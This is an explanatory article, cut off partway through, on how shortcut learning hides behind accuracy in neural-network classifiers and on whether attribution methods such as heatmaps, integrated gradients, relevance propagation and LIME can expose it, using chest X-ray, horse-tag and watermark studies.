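# Can explanations show that a neural network decides on merit? Explainability and the detection of hidden shortcuts

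## What a shortcut is and why accuracy does not expose it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and outputs a number, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Developers train the network on examples that people have labelled, rather than writing the rule that connects input to output themselves. They run the examples through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjust the weights little by little to reduce the error. They then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training.

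The finished network is a black box, meaning that anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can directly read how it decides. Anyone can inspect the weights, but there are too many of them (one pneumonia network discussed below had 6,963,081), and a single weight rarely means anything to a doctor. Explainability, or explainable AI, is the branch of research that tries to give people an account of how such a network reached its output. Much of the interest in it comes from one kind of failure, in which a network gives right answers by relying on something irrelevant to the question.

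### Spurious signals and merit

A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious signal. A model decides on merit when the features that influence its decision are ones a domain expert accepts as relevant to the task. A radiologist accepts a cloudy patch in the lung as evidence of pneumonia, but not the style of the letter "R" that a technician placed in the corner of the image. In hiring, the applicant's name might be a similar spurious signal.

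The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts formally. It starts from the subset of input features that solves the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

Separating spurious features from relevant ones takes domain knowledge, because the data don't show which are which. The survey's running example is a set of photographs that a network must sort into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well by responding to the background. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but with the same photographs and correlations, it would be relevant and the body spurious if the task were to classify the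 bird by habitat. A correlation can be spurious even when it is real, as this one is, since waterbirds do live on water. Other spurious correlations arise only from the way people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird photographs.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation objectionable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used the definition from statistics, a correlation that is not causal. The most common complaint, made in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it does harm (80) and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers made more than one complaint. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself". Merit is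 a matter of relevance, and a correlation can be irrelevant even if it meets other criteria. For example, a signal may hold up in every hospital in a country and still be the wrong basis for a diagnosis.

Networks learn shortcuts because training rewards only low error. The bird network receives images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. When an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label, training tends to settle on the easy one. It also tends to settle on a spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. For example, pneumonia varies much more in appearance from one X-ray to the next than a tag in the corner does.

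### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and a small tag appears on 80% of the sick patients' images and 20% of the healthy patients', perhaps because the ward that takes the worst cases uses the tag. A model that uses only the tag, answering "sick" when it is present and "healthy" when it is absent, classifies 400 patients in each group correctly, so its accuracy is 80%.

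The model also scores about 80% on new images from the same hospital, because they carry the tag in the same proportions. Testing on new images can catch a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it does not expose this shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the data developers hold back for testing often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

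Suppose the tag appears on a fraction *p* of the sick and a fraction *q* of the healthy. If the groups are of equal size, the accuracy of the tag-only model is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2. When *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, this is 80%. When the tag is equally common in both groups, *p* and *q* cancel and accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. In a hospital where 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy have the tag, the model would be right 20% of the time.

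Compare a second model that responds to the lungs and is right four times in five, tag or no tag.

| Images | Number | Tag-only model right | Lung model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with tag | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Sick, no tag | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Healthy, with tag | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Healthy, no tag | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

The two models are indistinguishable in the bottom row. The separate rows show which one uses only the tag, and reading them requires only a record of which images have the tag, not an explanation of the model. But someone must first have thought to record the tag.

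### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The best-known real case dates from 2018. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, then tested them on new patients at home and on patients from elsewhere. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. (The tag-only model above has an AUC of 0.80 at home.)

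The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on test images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), and a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network within one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A good part of the 0.931 therefore probably reflected which hospital took the X-ray.

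The results for the networks trained at a single hospital are less dramatic. The NIH network fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the test could have missed a real drop there. Even a real drop would not prove that a network used a shortcut, because the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily cases were labelled as pneumonia.

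To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues drew training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on test patients from the training hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is almost the same as the tag example, with the hospital in place of the tag, and it is much stronger evidence than the raw drop. The shortcut raised the network's score on the test its developers would normally run and lowered it in Indiana.

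Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A heatmap, an image that marks the regions that counted most, showed that this network responded to a metal token that technicians lay beside the patient. People often retell the study, as Bell and Wang do, as if the heatmap came from the pneumonia network. The heatmap shows that the token was available as a clue, but the evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited the hospital comes from the experiment with the pneumonia rates. The token was not necessary, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

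A clearer case came two years later, during the pandemic. Many groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). In the usual training data, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. In this arrangement, which they call near worst-case confounding, any systematic difference between the two sources, even in the lettering, predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

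DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from one region of Spain, which they expected to leave less room for shortcuts, but it hardly helped. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on images from that dataset and 0.70 on images from the second. Networks trained on the second had an AUC of 0.992 on its own images and 0.76 on images from the first. Measured from the 0.5 expected from guessing, roughly half of the apparent skill disappeared on images from new hospitals. The same gap appeared with simpler networks and with a stricter definition of a positive case.

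Heatmaps for these networks sometimes marked the lungs, but also the lettering, the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then ran a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of the input and leaves the rest alone to see whether the output changes. They swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

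These networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent".

### Shortcuts that travel

Testing every network at an outside hospital, as both studies might suggest, would have caught the worst of the COVID-19 networks, but it misses any shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the technician had taken the X-ray, about as well in new hospitals as in the hospitals that supplied their training data. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, relying on it raises the outside score too.

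The clearest example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors commonly use to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and that shows clearly on an X-ray. Public datasets contain many X-rays taken after treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that one network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so testing the network at a new hospital may not reveal the shortcut. Zech and colleagues had already warned that in an emergency department, a network that relies on drains might clear patients because they have no drain yet, and those are the patients who need the diagnosis.

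Comparing images with and without drains does expose the problem, as the rows of the table did for the tag, but the comparison is only as reliable as the records of which images contain drains. In their own tests of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and reports, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap (0.840 against 0.812), along with other signs of shortcuts. They also inspected five images and found drains in three that the dataset listed as having none. Some signals are even harder to record. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner among the known medical shortcuts and notes that a shortcut signal can be invisible to people.

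### The argument for explanations

The literature on explainability often claims that explanations are needed to ensure that a model relies on the right features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) says that in a self-driving car this reliance "must be guaranteed", and that explainable models are "a prerequisite" for such a guarantee. Its medical example is a system for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia, which learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were at lower risk. This was true in the data, because doctors had watched those patients more closely. A physician who could see the rule would reject it immediately, but one who saw only a good accuracy figure would have no reason to look for it.

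Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's face. They argue that without an understanding of how a model decides, "we can merely monitor behavior". DeGrave and colleagues similarly call explainable AI a prerequisite to clinical deployment, partly because outside testing can miss shortcuts that also work on outside data.

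The argument for explanations is that people should rely on a network for serious decisions only if it decides on merit. Accuracy cannot establish this, because a shortcut and a sound rule can have the same accuracy. An explanation identifies the features that affected the output, and an expert can check whether they are relevant. The argument concludes that explanations are needed to verify that a network decides on merit.

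Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained. Such an explanation can be wrong about the network. Its faithfulness (some papers say fidelity) is how well it identifies what caused the model's output. Its plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect or find convincing. For example, a heatmap that highlights the lungs to explain the tag-only model's decision would seem plausible to a radiologist, but it would be unfaithful because the model used only the tag.

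The argument therefore holds only if explanations are faithful in exactly the cases where a network relies on something it should not, and if there is no other way to discover that reliance. The COVID-19 study offers mixed evidence on the second condition. Heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to the markers, but they confirmed the network's dependence by swapping the markers and watching the output. Anyone who already suspected the markers could have done the same without a heatmap.

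## Heatmaps of the input and what they respond to

Heatmaps led researchers to both the horse shortcut and the COVID-19 shortcuts. A heatmap displays an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the features are the pixels, and the heatmap colours each pixel by its score. Each attribution method defines "contributed" differently.

### The plain gradient

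In a linear model, the weights already work as an attribution. If a model's score is 3 times the brightness of pixel A plus 0.1 times the brightness of pixel B, a change in A matters thirty times as much as the same change in B. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended this idea to deep networks. For very small changes to a given image, a deep network behaves almost like a linear model, and the weights of that approximate model are the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score rises or falls as the pixel gets slightly brighter.

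Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, similar to those run during training. Simonyan and colleagues then dropped the plus and minus signs, so their map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

The effect of slightly changing a pixel can differ from the pixel's contribution to the output. Suppose a tag in the corner of an X-ray has already made a network certain that the patient is sick. Making the tag slightly fainter may not change the output, so the gradient at the tag can be close to zero even though the tag determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input *x*. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger *x*. When *x* is 2, the output is 1 entirely because of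 *x*, but the gradient is 0.

### Integrated gradients

To solve this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For images this is usually a black picture. The method fades the baseline into the real image in small steps, computes the gradient at every step, averages these gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the total change in that pixel. For pixel *i* of an image *x*, with baseline *x*′ and network *F*, the score is

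IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the example with one input, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

This agreement holds in general. The pixels' scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, they approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

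The choice of baseline affects the scores. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even if the network relies on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from properties they thought any attribution should have, because they could not find a satisfactory experimental test. If a heatmap highlights something odd, the network may be relying on it or the attribution method may be at fault, and they could not distinguish these possibilities with any test they considered.

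### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that divides a network's output among the input pixels. The method gives the output neuron a quantity called relevance, equal to the network's output, and divides it among the neurons that feed into that neuron. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. A conservation rule keeps the total relevance the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

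The simplest way to divide relevance is in proportion to what each input contributed. Take a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 1 and 3. The first input contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the second contributes 1 × 3 = 3, which makes 5. If the neuron's relevance is also 5, it passes back 2 and 3. If the layers above had assigned it a relevance of 10, it would pass back 4 and 6. In symbols, neuron *j* sends its input *i* the share

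Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ

where *a* stands for the inputs and *w* for the weights. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them. A positive score marks evidence for the class in question, and a negative score marks evidence against it.

Conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance, and Bach and colleagues point out that some divisions satisfy it but mean nothing. The choice matters most when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a neuron, for a total of 1, and the neuron's relevance is also 1. The proportional rule passes back 5 and −4. If the contributions nearly cancelled, this rule would divide by a number close to zero and the shares would become enormous. One variant, the ε-rule, prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator. Another, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions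 separately. With the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their deep network, it passes back 2 and −1. The proportional and αβ results both add up to 1, so two legitimate versions of the method can produce different heatmaps of the same decision.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can also give different heatmaps for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, because its scores depend partly on how the developers built each network.

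### The horse and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to compare two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing objects of 20 classes. The model with the horse shortcut was a Fisher vector model, an older design that measures edge patterns in small patches of the image, summarises them in a long list of numbers, and feeds that list to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how consistently a model ranks horse photographs above the rest) of 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

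The deep network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner of the photograph. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. Such tags appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images to run a counterfactual test in both directions. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, but the deep network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

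They suggest two reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher vector model computes a separate set of numbers for each of several image regions, which makes it easy to pick up a mark that always sits in the same corner. The deep network had already learned what horse-like animals look like from ImageNet, which includes classes for zebras and sorrel horses.

But the deep network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the borders of the others, and on aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue. The network used the blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes, and noticed it only when a computer sorted the heatmaps into groups.

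The horse case shows that a heatmap can lead people to a shortcut they did not suspect. One success is not enough to determine how often heatmaps highlight marks that a model does not use, or miss marks that it does. To find out, researchers need models for which they already know which marks are used.

### The sanity checks of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. In one test, they replaced the weights of a network trained to recognise everyday objects and animals with random numbers, block by block from the output end to the input end, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network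 trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized, as it should. So did GradCAM, a coarser heatmap computed from the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it is computed backward through the network, produced the same crisp outline of a bird even when every weight was random. The outline closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network.

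Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in the heatmap after the weights in several blocks had been randomised. But randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this difference is the image itself, which appears in the heatmap even when the gradients are noise.

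Relevance propagation behaves similarly. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that in some networks its ε-rule gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that relevance propagation's heatmaps also still showed a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, and proposed a modified version that removed much of the outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients, and reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights.

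The checks gave people a good reason to stop using guided backpropagation in audits, but passing them is weak evidence that a method is fit for audits, because they compare a trained network with a ruined one. An auditor has to tell a network that relies on a tag from an equally accurate network that does not.

### Suppressor variables

The plain gradient passes the sanity checks, but it can assign importance to a feature that carries no information about the answer. Suppose the brightness of an X-ray patch is the sum of a signal *s*, which is 1 if the patient is sick and −1 if the patient is healthy, and a disturbance *d* from the image's exposure, which has nothing to do with the disease. The label is *y* = *s*. The two features are the brightness of the patch, x₁ = s + d, and the brightness of a blank corner, x₂ = d.

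The best model subtracts the corner from the patch, because x₁ − x₂ = s + d − d = s. If *d* is 1 or −1 with equal chance, there are four equally likely cases. The last two columns give this model's integrated-gradients scores with a baseline of zero. The proportional rule of relevance propagation gives the same scores.

| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
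| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A model that used only x₁ could be right at most three times in four, because x₁ = 0 is equally common among the sick and the healthy. A model that used only x₂ could do no better than chance. The model that uses both is always right. Its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two features look equally important if the signs are ignored. In the two middle rows, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the blank corner.

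Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version of this problem, with random noise in both features. They proved that the gradient, integrated gradients and several other popular methods give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same tendency in experiments, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists relevance propagation among the methods that share it.

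Wilming and colleagues also found methods that avoid the problem by using both the model and the statistics of its training data. One replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the example above, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Whether the other methods are wrong here depends on the definition of importance. Under the definition Wilming and colleagues adopt, which they call tentative, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The suppressor has no such association, so it cannot be important in this sense. But the model does use x₂, and brightening the corner changes the output, so a faithful explanation ought to include the corner.

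The result is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps are unfaithful, but it limits what an auditor can conclude from a faithful one. A heatmap that highlights the corner of an X-ray could come from a network that has learned a hospital's tag or from one that corrects sensibly for exposure. A counterfactual test has the same limitation, since changing the corner changes the output in both cases. The two cases differ in the data, because a shortcut needs a feature that predicts the label, and a person with the records can check for that correlation directly. In practice the distinction is less clear than in the example, because real suppressors often carry a little of the signal too, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge.

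### The watermark experiment of 2026

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks that differed in what a watermark meant during training, then compared their heatmaps of the same test images. The sanity checks had not made this comparison.

The task was to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, split equally between the two. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with a line of text. In the confounded setting, it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the same proportions as the tag in the hospital example. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help predict the animal. In the third setting, no training image had it. For each setting, Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks by combining five divisions of the data with five random starting points, then tested every network on images of all three kinds. The table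 gives the average AUC.

| Networks trained on | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced images | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Images without watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The top row shows that the confounded networks used a shortcut. They did better than any others on images like those they were trained on, but much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the animal. The balanced networks scored about the same on every set of images. An attribution method that can detect shortcuts should therefore give the watermark clearly more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

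Clark and colleagues tested five methods with their standard settings: integrated gradients, relevance propagation with the ε-rule, relevance propagation with the αβ-rule, deconvolution (a backward pass that keeps only positive values) and Gradient SHAP (which is related to integrated gradients). For each heatmap, they divided the average pixel importance in the watermark's area by the average pixel importance in the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that pixels in the area get average importance, and 2 means that they get twice as much. These are the average ratios for cat photographs with the watermark added. The ratios for dogs were similar, though mostly a little lower.

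| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network. The ratios were highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training and so could not have learned to use it as a clue. An edge detector, applied to the same images without any network, gave a ratio of 1.79.

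Clark and colleagues summarise the pattern with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a factor accounts for. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting accounted for only 2% or 3%, but when they included the networks trained without watermarks, the training setting accounted for 8% to 31%.

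The gap between the confounded and balanced networks was small but real and in the right direction for all five methods. Someone with both kinds of network and hundreds of heatmaps could detect it. An auditor usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with, and a ratio of 1.9 alone gives little indication of which kind of network produced it.

Because the watermark always sat in the same place, its absence was as good a clue as its presence, and a confounded network could use the empty space as evidence for a cat. The heatmaps did not show this. On cat photographs without the watermark, the ratio for the confounded networks was between 1.01 and 1.17. In the chest drain example discussed earlier, a network might clear a patient because they have no drain yet, and a heatmap of the X-ray would probably show nothing unusual where the drain would have been.

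Clark and colleagues attribute the pattern to salience, meaning that the methods respond to whatever is bright or sharply outlined in the test image. To test this, they reversed the brightness encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and retrained the networks. The images contained the same information and the networks were just as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Integrated gradients changed in the same way for the confounded and balanced networks. Much of this change occurred because a baseline of zero now meant a white image, and a pale watermark was close to it, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ was small. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark, which is consistent with these methods responding to edges rather than brightness.

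### Limits of the watermark experiment

The results from the networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence against the heatmaps than they seem. These networks' AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when balanced watermarks appeared on the test images, so the unfamiliar mark affected their outputs, and some of the importance the heatmaps gave it may have been warranted. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark's pixels, as a suppressor, to recover the picture underneath. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks therefore shows that the heatmaps hardly distinguish a shortcut from a harmless mark, but not that they misrepresent what influenced each network.

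A more serious limitation is that Clark and colleagues took absolute values, discarding the sign of every score. In the sanity checks, the signs were the part of the integrated-gradients map that responded to the network's weights. A confounded network should treat the watermark consistently as evidence for a dog, while in a balanced network the watermark's pixels might count both for and against a dog and cancel out. Without the signs, scores of 3 and −3 look the same as scores of 3 and 3. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that signed heatmaps would separate the two kinds of network better.

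The confounded networks also relied only partly on the shortcut. A network that used only the watermark would have scored 0.5 on the balanced images, but these networks scored 0.79, so they must have relied largely on the animals. A network that depended more on the watermark might have produced a more distinctive heatmap. The experiment also used only one logo and one fairly small type of network.

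A second experiment in the same paper partly addresses this. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, after darkening half the animals and brightening half the vehicles. This shortcut was stronger, and the networks' AUC fell from 0.968 on images altered this way to 0.643 on images where lightness did not predict the class. Four of the five methods still gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only in the networks that had learned to use it, which is what an auditor would want. It had not done this with the watermark, so an auditor could not have known in advance to trust it.

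### The horse case reconsidered

Clark and colleagues present the horse case as a likely example of this problem. On their account, the heatmap highlighted a conspicuous tag, the tag happened to appear mainly on horses, and people concluded that relevance propagation reveals what a model has learned. This criticism does not undermine the finding about the Fisher vector model, because cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car would have given the same results even if the heatmap had highlighted the tag by luck.

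The case also provides some evidence for the method. The deep network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, not the tag, and it did not change when the researchers removed the tag. If heatmaps responded only to conspicuous marks, the tag should have stood out in this heatmap too. The comparison is loose because the two models worked in very different ways, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for them, which may explain part of the difference.

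The watermark experiment undermines the inference that a model relies on whatever mark its heatmap highlights. The lettering on a chest X-ray is bright and sharp-edged, so a heatmap might well highlight it even if the network doesn't use it. DeGrave and colleagues could draw their conclusion about the COVID-19 networks because they went on to swap the markers.

The opposite inference, that a model has no shortcuts because its heatmaps show nothing suspicious, is no safer. People who looked through the heatmaps of the aeroplane photographs missed the plain blue borders, which had no noticeable edges or lettering. Editing the image can expose either kind of error, but only after someone has thought of the feature to edit. Procedures that use heatmaps without editing the images, such as training a network until its heatmaps avoid a forbidden region, have no protection against either error.

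## Simplified stand-in models and Shapley values

LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, automatically hide many different combinations of features, record the model's output each time, and use the outputs to calculate a score for every feature. The auditor therefore does not have to choose a feature first. In their general form, both methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any black box.

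### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Like the plain gradient, it relies on a complex network behaving almost like a simple model near the input in question. LIME fits such a simple model and presents it as the explanation. For an image, the steps are:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
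2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible.
6. Read the linear model's coefficients as the patches' scores.

The fit minimises the sum, over all copies *z*, of

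π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where *f*(*z*) is the network's output, *g*(*z*) is the linear model's prediction, and π(*z*) is the weight. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a few patches (ten in one of the paper's examples) to have a nonzero coefficient. For text, it hides words instead of patches.

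Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. Highlighting image patches cannot explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour belongs to the whole image. And if the network is far from linear even near the original input, no linear model will fit it well there. They suggest measuring how well the linear model predicts the network's outputs and reporting this with the explanation.

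### The husky and the wolf

To find out whether explanations help people notice a shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

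They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

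The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group took a second look without them, and 12 students had already thought of the snow. The experiment also did not include a classifier that ignored the snow, so it could not show whether LIME would have highlighted the snow anyway. Clark and colleagues later made that kind of comparison for watermarks and heatmaps.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on a classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. The classifier sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism, and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly always in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words. It did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on new web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). People recruited online,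 who were not machine-learning experts, could usually pick the better classifier by comparing explanations. They also did well with simpler explanations, made by deleting the most influential words one at a time until the answer changed, though LIME worked better.

### Shapley values

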